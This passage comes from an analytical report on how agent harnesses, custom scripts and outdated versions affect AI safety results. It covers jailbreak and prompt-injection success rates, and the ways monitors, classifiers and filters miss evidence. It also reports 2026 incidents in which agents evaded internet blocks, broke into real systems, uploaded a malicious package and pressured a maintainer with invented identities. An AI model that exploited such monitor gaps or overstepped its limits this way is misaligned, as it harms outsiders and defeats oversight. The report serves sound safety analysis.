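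These models were answering questions, and only about a quarter of the ReAct runs included a tool call. None of the tools could change anything outside the test. The near-zero result for ReAct is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can send emails or delete files.

### Harmful requests to chemistry agents

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, compared four GPT models on their own with the same models inside each of five harnesses that other researchers had built for scientific work. They used 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more harmful, and made each one plainly, in two reworded forms, and through an automated attack that adapts to the model's earlier responses. They collected three answers to each plain or reworded request, and counted the request as successful if any of the three was harmful.

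On its own, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help with 2% of the plain requests, which did not disguise their purpose. When the same requests were made inside a harness, the rate was 2% in STELLA, 4% in CACTUS, 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. The harness made little difference to GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models. Its rate on plain requests stayed the same in three harnesses and fell by 2 percentage points in the other two.

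The five harnesses and four models make 20 pairs. On plain requests, the harmful rate stayed level or fell in ten pairs, rose by 2 to 4 points (one or two requests out of 50) in four, and rose by 10 to 70 points in the other six. The median change was an increase of 1 point. The mean was an increase of 9.5 points, almost all of it from those six pairs. An evaluator who tested only CACTUS and STELLA would have seen no change larger than 4 points with any model.

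Under the automated attack, success rates rose in 19 of the 20 pairs. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 without a harness, and on 38% to 60% inside the five harnesses. GPT-5.5's rate on plain requests was 4% both with and without STELLA, but the attack succeeded on 54% of requests inside that harness. Even GPT-6-Luna's rate under attack rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. The one exception was GPT-5.2 inside CACTUS, where the rate fell from 56% to 36%. A harness can therefore seem to preserve a model's safety on plain requests but fail to preserve it under attack.

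Lee and colleagues could not determine which part of a harness caused these changes, because each harness alters the instructions, context, tools and number of model calls all at once. When they switched off external tools in STELLA with GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate went from 54% to 52%. Without memory, it was 56%. In Biomni, the rate went from 56% to 60% without tools. These rates are all far above the 2% for the model alone, so tools and memory are probably not the main cause. But removing one part can also disrupt the others, and Lee and colleagues treat these results as exploratory.

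The study also has weaknesses that make the size of the danger uncertain. It ran the adaptive attack only once for each pair. GPT-5.5 judged which answers were harmful, and no chemist checked whether they would work. DrugAgent reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 62% to 28%, so some of the model's harmful answers may have been chemically wrong. Still, GPT-5.2 refused 99% of plain requests on its own and only 19% inside DrugAgent.

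### Agents that work with files and messages

In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of failure, in which the user's request is harmless but the agent encounters a malicious instruction while carrying it out. Each of their 128 cases plants the instruction in material such as a document, a message or a plug-in's description. They ran four models in each of three general-purpose harnesses, repeating every case three times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded.

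| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

The choice of model affected the rate more than the choice of harness. The rate ranges from 24% for MiniMax to 67% for Kimi when averaged over the three harnesses, and from 33% in Nanobot to 55% in OpenClaw when averaged over the four models. Kimi had the highest rate in every harness, though only narrowly in Hermes, so a test in any one of them would have given a useful warning about it.

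Moving from OpenClaw to Hermes lowered GLM's rate by 31 points and raised DeepSeek's by 11, so an evaluator couldn't test in OpenClaw and apply the same correction to every model. The two models were practically tied in OpenClaw, but GLM's rate was a third of DeepSeek's in Nanobot.

These rates describe the whole set-up, including anything the harness blocked, so they don't isolate the model's judgement. GLM explicitly identified a security risk in 92% of its OpenClaw runs and the attack succeeded in 55%, so in at least 47% of runs the model identified a risk and the attack still succeeded. It also identified a risk in nearly all of its Nanobot runs, so better recognition can account for only a small part of the difference between the two harnesses.

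Liu and colleagues built HarnessAudit, a test that scores an agent's whole trajectory. Its 210 tasks cover eight fields, including finance, healthcare, legal compliance and software engineering. The requests are harmless, but each task includes tools and records that the agent has no permission to use. Hidden logs record every tool call, every record the agent opens and every message between agents. One score measures how well the agent stays within its limits. A 1 means no violations, and serious violations lower the score more than minor ones.

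Liu and colleagues tested three models both in OpenClaw and in each maker's own product. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.34 in OpenClaw and 0.43 in Claude Code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38 and 0.53. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 in OpenClaw but 0.34 in Codex. All three completed more of their tasks in the maker's product. The researchers attribute GPT-5.4's lower score in Codex to the many more actions it took there, since violations accumulate as a run gets longer.

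GPT-5.4 respected limits less well in Codex than in OpenClaw, so mainstream products don't always show a model at its safest. However, Liu and colleagues ran each model in its own maker's product and not in those of other model makers, so their results don't show whether Codex would have the same effect on Claude.

They also compared single agents with teams of agents, which is relevant to systems like Allianz's Nemo that divide a claim among several agents. Single agents scored an average of 0.91 for using only permitted tools and 0.85 for opening only permitted records. Teams scored 0.64 and 0.63.

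*REDAgentBench* (2026), a blog post on Codex security, summarises a benchmark of the same name by Chen and colleagues that found a smaller difference between harnesses. In 1,661 test cases, the same Qwen model carried out the harmful action 69.9% of the time in Hermes and 61.1% in Codex. With that many cases, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the model was unsafe in both harnesses, so anyone who tested it in only one would have been right to conclude that it was unsafe in the other.

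Chen and colleagues also replayed cases that had ended in harm, adding a reminder of the specific rule that applied. Confirmed violations fell by 74 percentage points, while adding neutral text instead had no meaningful effect. A custom harness could add such a reminder automatically or leave it out, and that choice could matter more than the difference between Hermes and Codex.

The effect of a harness on ability also depends on the model. In Lee and colleagues' science test, DrugAgent lowered accuracy by 34 points for GPT-5.2 and 30 for GPT-5.6-Luna, but by only 10 for GPT-5.5. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a capability study, uses a design that would also suit safety research. It compares model-harness pairs on matched tasks that researchers can replay from the same starting state, which makes it easier to tell whether the model or the harness caused a failure.

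### Predicting the next harness

Suppose an evaluator tests one model in ten harnesses. Compared with the model alone, the rate of harmful behaviour rises by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between harnesses. A company then asks what to expect in an eleventh, untested harness.

The 95% confidence interval for the average effect is

2 ± 2.26 × 5 / √10 ≈ 2 ± 3.6

or from about −1.6 to +5.6 points. (The 2.26 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for having only ten harnesses.) That interval describes the average over all harnesses of this kind. The company is asking about one harness, so it needs a prediction interval, which also includes the spread between harnesses:

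2 ± 2.26 × 5 × √(1 + 1/10) ≈ 2 ± 11.9

The resulting range for the eleventh harness runs from about 10 points safer to about 14 points more dangerous, even though the average effect is small. Under the same assumptions, there is about an 8% chance that it makes the model less safe by more than 10 points, so about 80 of a thousand such harnesses would do so.

Testing more than ten harnesses would not help much. With a hundred, the evaluator would know the average to within 1 point either way, but the prediction interval would still run from about −8 to +12 because harnesses would still differ from one another. With very few harnesses, the interval is almost useless. For the three that Gringras tested, it runs from 16 points safer to 22 points less safe.

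The calculation treats all eleven harnesses as random draws from one population. That assumption fails if the first ten are the most popular harnesses and the eleventh is homemade. Popular harnesses have professional maintainers and many users who report faults, and their developers may copy one another's designs. The 5-point spread among popular harnesses may not apply to scripts that individual employees wrote. The true range for those scripts could be wider or centred elsewhere, and testing more popular harnesses would not reveal it.

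The formula also assumes that the effects follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but in the chemistry results most changes were near zero and a few were very large, so an upper limit of +14 could be far too low.

Measurement noise, however, can make harnesses seem more different than they are. If the true harmful rate were 10% in every harness and the evaluator used 50 requests in each, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 4 points through chance alone. Noise of that size would account for most of the observed standard deviation of 5 points, leaving a real one of under 3 points. With 1,000 requests per harness, chance would contribute only about 1 point.

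### The case that behaviour mostly carries over

Evaluators can arguably rely on results from other harnesses more than the worst examples suggest. Two of Gringras's three harnesses had almost no average effect, and much of the third's effect came from missing answer options. In 14 of the 20 chemistry pairs, the harmful rate on plain requests changed by no more than 4 points. Some models also seem fairly robust. Gemini 3 Pro's overall safety score changed by 2.3 points in ReAct, 0.2 with the critic and 0.8 in map-reduce.

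Custom agents may also be simpler than the harnesses that caused the most trouble. In Pan and colleagues' survey, many took only a few steps before a person intervened. Such agents are probably more like ReAct than like map-reduce or DrugAgent. If the tail is mostly short loops around a well-trained model, mainstream results could be a decent guide to how most of it behaves.

This argument seems right for the typical custom agent that handles ordinary requests. It is much weaker for agents that strangers can attack, because the automated attack in the chemistry study worked better in nearly every harness than on the model alone. It is also little help to someone responsible for a particular untested agent, who can't know whether that agent is typical.

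The typical agent is also a poor guide to total harm, which depends on the mean. Suppose the 998 rarely used set-ups in the earlier example are equally active. If 950 of them have the mainstream rate of one incident per 1,000 sessions and the other 48 have a rate 50 times higher, the average is about 3.4 per 1,000. Mainstream results would carry over to 95% of the set-ups but understate the group's total harm by a factor of more than three. An evaluator who picked ten set-ups at random would have about a 61% chance of missing all 48 high-rate ones.

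## Why safety tools can lose accuracy on custom and outdated agents

A model that behaves the same in every harness could still be less safe in some of them, because its monitors and filters might work less well there. Monitors and filters get much of their information from the harness, such as logs, the conversation record and descriptions of the agent's tools. An engineer who writes a harness for one company has no particular reason to supply this information in the form a monitor expects.

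### What a drop in accuracy costs

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions in a month, and 20 of them are harmful. In a mainstream product, its monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. It finds 18 of the 20 and raises

0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100

false alarms, so about one alarm in seven is real.

If a custom harness lowers the detection rate to 60% and raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, the monitor finds 12 harmful sessions and raises

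0.05 × 9,980 = 499

false alarms. Only one alarm in 43 is now real.

The extra false alarms cause a larger loss than the six additional misses. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the work grows from about 20 hours to 85. A company that still has only about 20 hours can review 118 of the 511 alarms. If its reviewers pick them at random, they will reach about three of the 12 real ones.

Reviewers may also stop reading alarms carefully. A reviewer who checks 40 alarms in a day now has a 39% chance of finding only false ones, compared with about 0.1% before. After a few such days, they may start closing alarms at a glance. The company could reduce the number of alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more harmful sessions.

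The 60% and 5% figures are invented, but reviewing false alarms can be a serious burden even when a monitor has a high detection rate. *SafetyDrift* (2026) reports a monitor with a 94.7% detection rate and an 11.8% false-positive rate. At those rates, the company would find 19 of its 20 harmful sessions and have nearly 1,200 false alarms to review.

### Evidence that never reaches the decision

A monitor usually reads specific fields in a structured record. It might look for the user's text in a field called `messages`. If the framework also accepts that text in a field called `input`, the agent can work normally while the monitor checks an empty field.

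Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, confirmed 18 failures of this general kind in 11 software projects that developers use to build or guard agents. For each failure, Liao compared the versions just before and after the repair. Liao placed a recognisable marker, such as the name of a forbidden tool, only in the part of the system that the repair had changed, then checked whether the marker reached the monitor and, where relevant, whether the right action followed.

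In NeMo Guardrails, a detector correctly flagged forbidden text, but no code connected that result to the decision to block, so the text went through. Testing only the detector would have missed this failure.

In 14 of the 18 cases, the failure affected an enforcement step, such as blocking an output or pausing for human approval. Liao found the cases by starting from known repairs, so they don't show how common such failures are. A random batch of 55 code changes contained none. But these were public projects whose maintainers eventually found the faults, and a company that writes its own harness has to find such faults itself.

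A homemade log can also omit information a monitor needs. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a safety filter has to examine the available tools, the tool calls and their results, because the user's first instruction doesn't reveal every failure. A monitor would miss those failures if the log recorded only the user's request and the final answer.

### Rules that drop out of the history

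Compaction is when a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary. If the summary omits a restriction the user set, both the model and any monitor that relies on the summary can miss it. For example, if the user said "don't deploy until I've reviewed this" and the summary leaves that out, a later deployment looks like ordinary work to the monitor.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. It looks for the user's stated limits in the transcript at each check, but compaction can remove the message containing them, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page. A user who needs a guarantee can write a deny rule, which Claude Code stores separately and applies before the classifier runs.

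Estimates of how much compaction loses vary widely. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two were missing after the tenth. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which compaction kept 17% of users' constraints on average. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them preserved most, so a harness developer can avoid much of the loss.

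*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from a problem in which the rule remains but the model uses it less as the conversation grows. Giving the monitor the full transcript would solve the deletion problem but could make the other one worse.

Long-term memory can lose restrictions too. Suppose a manager approves one refund above the usual limit, and the agent's memory records only that refunds above the limit are allowed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. A monitor that treated the memory as company policy would let the next large refund through.

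Mainstream products have these problems too, but a test of one product's method doesn't cover the others. Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks* (2026) cites a source-code survey that found seven compaction strategies among 13 open-source coding agents.

### Private tools and wider permissions

Many monitors can recognise the danger in `rm -rf`, a standard command that deletes a folder and everything in it. But suppose an insurer's agent has a tool called `close_case`, which also erases the customer's scanned documents. A monitor that hasn't seen the tool's documentation would probably let the call through.

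Missing context also causes false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier by default trusts only the folder where Claude Code is working and the online copies of that project, so it may block an agent from saving files to a company's own cloud storage until someone lists that storage as trusted. It also receives the agent's commands but not their output, so it can lack a fact the agent has just looked up, such as whether a code repository is public.

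Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the classifier may allow a risky action when the agent lacks context about its environment. Poor information about a company's systems can therefore lead to both more missed risks and more false alarms, as in the worked example. A good description of those systems should reduce both, but somebody has to write it and keep it current.

Wider permissions let an agent do things that the test never included. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful edits in tests on an agent that can only edit files in one folder, and a company then uses the monitor on its own agent, which has an administrator's password. The company's agent can also create user accounts, but the 90% detection rate was measured only on file edits. Even if the monitor caught 90% of harmful account changes too, each one it missed could do much more damage.

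Agents with more tools may also be harder to protect. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety and protective filters, found that performance fell steadily as the number of tools and turns increased. It also reports that most earlier agent safety benchmarks used simulated or purpose-built environments instead of the frameworks developers deploy. Some safety tools may therefore have had little testing even on mainstream agents.

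### Jobs split among several agents

A monitor that reads a whole session can catch a data leak that no single step reveals, but it can lose this advantage when the job is split among several agents.

In an example from *SafetyDrift*, someone asks for a summary of customer feedback to share with the team. If one agent searches the customer database, another writes the summary and a third sends it, a custom harness might store three separate logs, and each would look harmless. The monitor in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, can't connect such steps because it receives no conversation history and no information about which agent acted. It scores each message or tool call for suspicion from 0 to 1 and, by default, blocks those with scores of 0.5 or higher.

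Claude Code checks its sub-agents at three points. A classifier reviews the task before a sub-agent starts, the sub-agent's actions go through the same checks as the main agent's, and the classifier reviews the sub-agent's work and final report at the end. A company that builds its own team of agents has to create equivalent checks, or at least give all logs from the same job a shared label so that a monitor can combine them.

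### Behaviour that changes between releases

Some monitors flag sessions that look unusual, but what counts as usual depends on the harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, all running the same model. Each release attempted the same 50 programming tasks twice.

The 35 releases solved between 23% and 39% of tasks, with no significant trend over time. Some of that spread is probably noise. The two runs of a task gave the same result 87.7% of the time, which implies a chance error of about 2.5 percentage points in each release's score. With that much error, the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points, compared with the 16 observed.

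The agent's activity changed much more. Across releases, average tool calls per task ranged from 6.9 to 14.3, and average tokens per task from about 217,000 to 668,000. One release passed all of the project's automated checks but used 52% more tokens than its predecessor, which had come out a day earlier, while solving the same share of tasks.

Suppose a monitor flags sessions with unusually many tool calls, and a company sets the limit so that 1% of ordinary sessions exceed it. If sessions average 6.9 calls with a standard deviation of 4 and follow a bell curve, the limit is about 16. If the company then switches to a release that averages 14.3 calls with the same spread, and keeps the same limit, about 32% of ordinary sessions will be flagged. A company that switched from the busier release to the quieter one would get few false alarms but could miss a session that was very unusual for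 the quieter release.

The study covered one harness and one model, and it measured coding performance, not safety or the accuracy of any monitor. But it shows that a monitor's baseline for normal behavior can become outdated even when the model stays the same. This problem affects mainstream products more often than a script nobody edits, since the five harnesses whose development the researchers tracked averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week.

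A narrow custom agent may be easier to monitor than a mainstream one. If a claims agent should only use four tools, a simple rule can flag any attempt to use any other. Someone still has to write that rule for the agent, because a monitor tuned on coding sessions would not include it.

### Fixes that don't reach old versions

Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that most coding agents update themselves or press their users to upgrade. A fix can still fail to reach an agent if its owner has pinned an old version, copied the harness code into another project or stopped maintaining the server it runs on. A company still running the version from just before the repair in Liao's paired tests would keep missing the same evidence, even though the fix was public.

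Claude Code's built-in rules also vary by version. For example, in version 2.1.257 and later, the classifier by default blocks an agent's attempts to get credentials that belong to the machine it runs on, but earlier versions lack that rule.

An up-to-date product can also lack new rules. An administrator who adds company-specific rules has to include the entry `"$defaults"` in the list to keep Anthropic's rules and receive later changes to them. Without that entry, the custom list replaces the built-in one. If the administrator omits it from the list that covers destructive actions, the classifier loses its built-in rules against production deployments and against downloading code and running it immediately.

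Newer versions are less strict in some respects. Recent versions of Claude Code normally start in auto mode, whereas older ones started in a mode that asks the user before most actions. Version 2.1.211 also lets the agent upload changes to more code branches without asking. An old installation with an attentive user might therefore be safer than a new one that nobody watches.

If the abandoned mailbox script requests the provider's newest model, it would benefit from any better safety training, but nobody would add an approval step or narrow its access.

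### When a provider retires the interface

OpenAI's Assistants API, which let developers store an agent's instructions on OpenAI's servers, shut down on 26 August 2026. OpenAI had announced the date a year earlier. It told developers in an email, which *Deprecation Notice* reproduces on a Zoho help forum, that the API would keep working until then but would get no new features or support for new models. Agents that stayed on the API therefore had no access to newer models during its last year.

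The shutdown revealed some agents that their owners had forgotten or never known about. In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a help bot that had stopped working the day before. A former employee had created it by hand years earlier, and nobody had kept a copy of its instructions. Another user knew that the interface was closing but not that their organisation used it. Microsoft's support site offered customers of its version of the API a log search to find agents they "may have forgotten about".

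These reports can't show how many agents stopped working, but they suggest that a retired interface creates a different risk from an old harness on a company's own server. When the provider switches off the interface, the agent stops and can do no further harm, apart from leaving its users without a service. Some providers of add-on products shut down their assistants. OpenWidget's *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026), for example, announced that the company would turn off its assistant the day before the deadline and would not support the replacement. By contrast, an old harness on a company's own server can keep running as long as its model remains available.

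One reply in the forum thread suggested rebuilding the agent by using OpenAI's prompt generator to write new instructions from a description of its job. The rebuilt agent might answer customers much as before but lack a restriction that the former employee had added after an incident. Earlier safety test results would not cover the rebuilt agent, and nobody could check what had changed without the original instructions.

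Migrating an old agent can also move it to another interface that will be retired. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* suggests turning old assistants into reusable prompts, but warns that OpenAI is retiring reusable prompts too.

### Tools at the model's API or on the network

A safety tool can run outside the harness. If an agent uses a model on a provider's servers, the provider receives every prompt and generates every proposed action, so it can check both. A company can also send its agents' traffic through a gateway, a server that inspects requests before passing them on. This is a strong reason to worry less about custom agents, because these tools can work even if the agent's builder did nothing about safety. They may be the only protection available for the mailbox script.

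A 2026 test by the security vendor Lasso Security suggests that how well even these tools work can depend on the harness. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* describes how Lasso built an agent that tried to extract confidential information or harmful content from simulated business applications. Lasso ran it with five models in two harnesses, LangChain's deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Each combination attempted 20 missions five times, for 1,000 runs in total. All requests went through the same gateway to Microsoft's Azure platform, with the same relaxed filter settings.

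On four missions, Azure's content filter blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attempts in the deepagents harness and none of the matching attempts in the Claude Agent SDK harness. Each mission had five runs per harness, so the filter apparently blocked nearly all of the deepagents attempts. A Lasso researcher concluded that a filter's effectiveness depends on the format of the request as well as its content.

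The test doesn't establish that format was the cause. The harnesses also added different text to the prompt, and the filter may have reacted to that. The deepagents harness put about 7,000 characters of its own instructions after Lasso's, while the Claude Agent SDK put most of its instructions in its tool descriptions. The SDK also needed a translation layer to work with models from other companies. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that translation interrupted tool use and ended many of another model's attacks early. If it also shortened GPT-5.4's attacks, the filter would have had fewer requests to block. Both harnesses are established products, so the result isn't evidence that filters work worse on custom agents in general.

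Even a safety tool that runs on the provider's servers depends partly on the agent's software. Claude Code can ask Anthropic's servers to review its actions, but only fairly recent versions do so. If a gateway between the two drops the request, Claude Code uses its own classifier, and if the gateway garbles the answer, Claude Code denies the action. A homemade harness would need its own way of handling these failures.

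A safety tool at the API also receives data on only part of what an agent does. It can read a proposed call to `close_case`, but it may not receive a record of whether the harness ran the call or what the call erased. If the harness deletes old files on a timer without calling the model, the provider receives no record of the deletion. If two agents on the same job use models from different companies, each provider receives only its own model's part of the work. If the model is self-hosted, its traffic doesn't go through a provider's API at all.

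Network tools can block a connection to an unknown address whatever harness the agent uses, but encryption often hides what the agent is sending. These tools can also miss file deletions on the computer where the agent runs, because deleting files there may produce no network traffic.

Anthropic reports that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen, and says that model-level protection isn't enough on its own. Limits in the systems that agents act on are a useful addition because they don't depend on recognising harmful behaviour. For example, a payments system can refuse every refund above $500, whether the request comes from Claude Code, a custom claims agent or a forgotten script, though it would still pay a $50 refund to the wrong customer.

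## Whether risk concentrates in the untested tail

A monitor's poor performance on an agent matters little if the agent rarely does anything dangerous. The argument's fourth premise is that harm per unit of activity is at least as high outside mainstream deployments as inside them. If the rate is much higher outside, a small amount of untested activity could cause most of the harm.

### How much harm a small share can cause

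Let u be the untested share of activity. Let k be the expected harm from a unit of untested activity, divided by the expected harm from a unit of everything else. If a unit of tested activity causes 1 unit of harm on average, tested activity causes 1 − u in total and untested activity causes uk. The untested share of all harm is therefore

uk / (1 − u + uk)

When k is 1, this is simply u. Risk concentrates in the untested activity whenever k is above 1, and half of all harm lies there when

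k = (1 − u) / u

That is 999 if u is 0.1%, 99 if u is 1%, and about 5.7 if u is 15%. The table gives the untested share of all harm for other values of k.

| Untested share of activity | k = 0.2 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 15% | 3% | 15% | 47% | 78% | 95% |
| 50% | 17% | 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

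Even if the 0.1% of internal coding traffic that OpenAI's monitor missed in March 2026 were 100 times as dangerous as the rest, it would cause only 9% of the harm. If 15% of activity is untested, it would cause nearly half of the harm if it were just five times as dangerous as the rest.

The value of k depends on the unit of activity. In the earlier example of an insurer, nine custom agents ran 3,000 of the day's 4,000 sessions but made only 12,000 of its 52,000 tool calls. Suppose they caused 30% of the harm. Per session, k is

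(0.3 / 0.7) × (1,000 / 3,000) ≈ 0.14

and per tool call it is

(0.3 / 0.7) × (40,000 / 12,000) ≈ 1.4

The fourth premise is false if we measure in sessions and true if we measure in tool calls, although the harm is the same. Anyone who quotes a value of k should therefore give its unit and use the same unit for u.

### Why k has to include severity

Expected harm is the frequency of incidents multiplied by their average severity, so k is the product of two ratios:

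k = (tail frequency / mainstream frequency) × (tail severity / mainstream severity)

Suppose an insurer's claims agents go wrong twice as often per session as its coding agent, but a wrong payment costs $250 on average and a coding failure costs $2,500. Then k is 2 × 0.1, or 0.2. The claims agents do a fifth as much damage per session, although a count of incidents would make them look twice as dangerous. An old script with an administrator's password might go wrong half as often as the coding agent but cost 40 times as much per failure, which gives a k of 20.

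Average severity is hard to estimate when a few incidents cause most of the damage. If 99 incidents in 100 cost $100 and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $10,100. A random sample of 50 incidents would have a 61% chance of including only the $100 kind, which would make the estimated average about 100 times too low. Rarely used agents produce few incidents to study, so it makes sense to look at what their permissions would let them do as well as what they have done so far.

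### Reasons to expect a high k

Custom agents can hold broad permissions for years, as the abandoned mailbox script does. These permissions make the script's mistakes more severe, even if it makes no more of them than a mainstream product does.

A rarely used agent also has few people to notice its faults. Suppose a fault harms one session in 100. In a product with 10,000 sessions a day, it harms about 100 a day, so users report it and the developer fixes it within a week. By then it has harmed 700 of the year's 3.65 million sessions, or about 190 per million. In a script that runs once a night, the same fault harms three or four sessions a year, and the script may go out of use before anyone reports it. The script's rate therefore stays at 10,000 per million sessions, 52 times the product's. The ratio would be only about 4 if the product changed often and its new releases introduced one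 such fault every month.

Some organisations use models without the usual safeguards, almost entirely outside mainstream products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's generally released models come with classifiers that check inputs and outputs for prohibited hacking activity. Cybersecurity evaluators and some early-access partners get models with those safeguards reduced. An ordinary customer who builds a custom agent on a released model keeps the classifiers, so this reason to expect more risk in the tail applies to a small group of set-ups, though those set-ups could be very dangerous.

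Without maintenance, an agent may keep running on an older model, but that doesn't always make it riskier. In a simulated hacking exercise, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An agent still running on Mythos 5 would have missed that improvement. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite trend among OpenAI's models. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the new model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, so an owner who never upgraded would have been better off on this measure.

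### Reasons to expect a low k

Most custom agents probably do narrow work with few tools, and Pan and colleagues found that many stop for human input within ten steps. According to Anthropic, the runs in which Claude models broke into real systems in 2026 each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An agent that stops after ten steps can still send a customer's records to the wrong person, but it has little opportunity for a long, elaborate intrusion.

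Weaker models may also be less able to do serious damage. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test of seven models in which ten runs went out of bounds. Claude Mythos 5, one of the strongest models, was responsible for nine of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one. The other five models had none in 44 runs between them, though with so few runs their true rate could still be as high as about 7%. This argument applies much better to ambitious misconduct than to accidents, because a weak model is more likely than a strong one to misread an email and delete the wrong attachment.

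Attackers also have less reason to study an agent that only one company uses. A method for manipulating a popular product may work on thousands of victims, and the attacker might not know that the mailbox script exists. But obscurity wouldn't protect the script from attacks that target no one in particular. In AISI's test, one agent tried to leave malicious instructions where other automated AI systems might pick them up. A malicious email sent to a million addresses could reach the mailbox script in the same way.

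Which of these reasons are strongest depends on the agent. The value of k could be well below 1 for a narrow claims agent with an attentive reviewer and far above 1 for an unattended script with full access.

### One fault that reaches everyone

Mainstream products are risky too, because one fault can affect all of their users at once. Suppose one product runs 900,000 sessions a year and 1,000 small set-ups run 100 each. The product and the small set-ups each have a 1% chance per year of a fault that harms one session in 100.

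The small set-ups produce about ten harmful sessions a year, spread over about ten unconnected faults. The product has none in 99 years out of 100 and 9,000 in the remaining year. That averages 90 a year, so harm per session is the same in both groups and k is exactly 1. But the 9,000 could be much worse than 900 separate batches of ten, because they would all happen together, possibly at companies that rely on one another, and the people who repair such damage could not keep up.

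Anyone especially worried about large disasters therefore has good reason to spend more effort on mainstream products than k alone would suggest. Testing the product also takes little effort for what it covers, since one set-up accounts for 90% of the activity and one fix protects all of that activity.

The contrast is less sharp in practice because small set-ups aren't independent. Many run on the same few models and share components such as LangGraph, so a fault in a shared model or component could reach the product and hundreds of custom agents in the same week.

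### The 2026 incidents by setting

Several organisations reported in 2026 that AI agents had broken into real systems or attacked real people. The most serious reports all concern cybersecurity evaluations, mostly capture-the-flag exercises in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems, and Anthropic later reported a fourth. The four cases involved seven runs, all of exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic ran the models without its usual cyber safeguards and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The worst effects came from four runs of one exercise, which reached a database holding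 several hundred rows of a real company's data.

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran one challenge 122 times with different models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, the agent went beyond the permitted scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

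During internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of this activity, and the company had reduced its safeguards for the tests.

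| Incident | Who ran the agents | Safeguards | Internet access | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, seven runs | Anthropic, in a partner's exercises | Off | Open by mistake | Anthropic, while searching old logs |
| AISI, ten runs | AISI | Filters against hacking off | Allowed on purpose | AISI's security team |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | Reduced | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

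AISI groups these incidents with a case at Meta, because in all of them the agents' only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

All three incidents in the table arose in specialised set-ups that few people used. On a simple count, this strongly supports the view that risk concentrates in the untested tail, but these set-ups have little in common with an insurer's claims agent or an employee's mailbox script. They combined some of the most capable models in existence with tasks that called for hacking, and their operators had deliberately removed protections.

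They do support the narrower claim that monitoring tends to be weakest in unusual set-ups. Anthropic had already built monitoring for its internal coding agents, but says this work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding traffic also did not help with the July incident, which arose in evaluations that the monitoring apparently did not cover.

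The Anthropic incidents also show that an agent with no users can harm outsiders. In one run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The agent's set-up was obscure, but the package reached its victims through a service that programmers everywhere use, so a set-up that accounts for a small share of activity can still have many victims.

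### OpenAI's published cases

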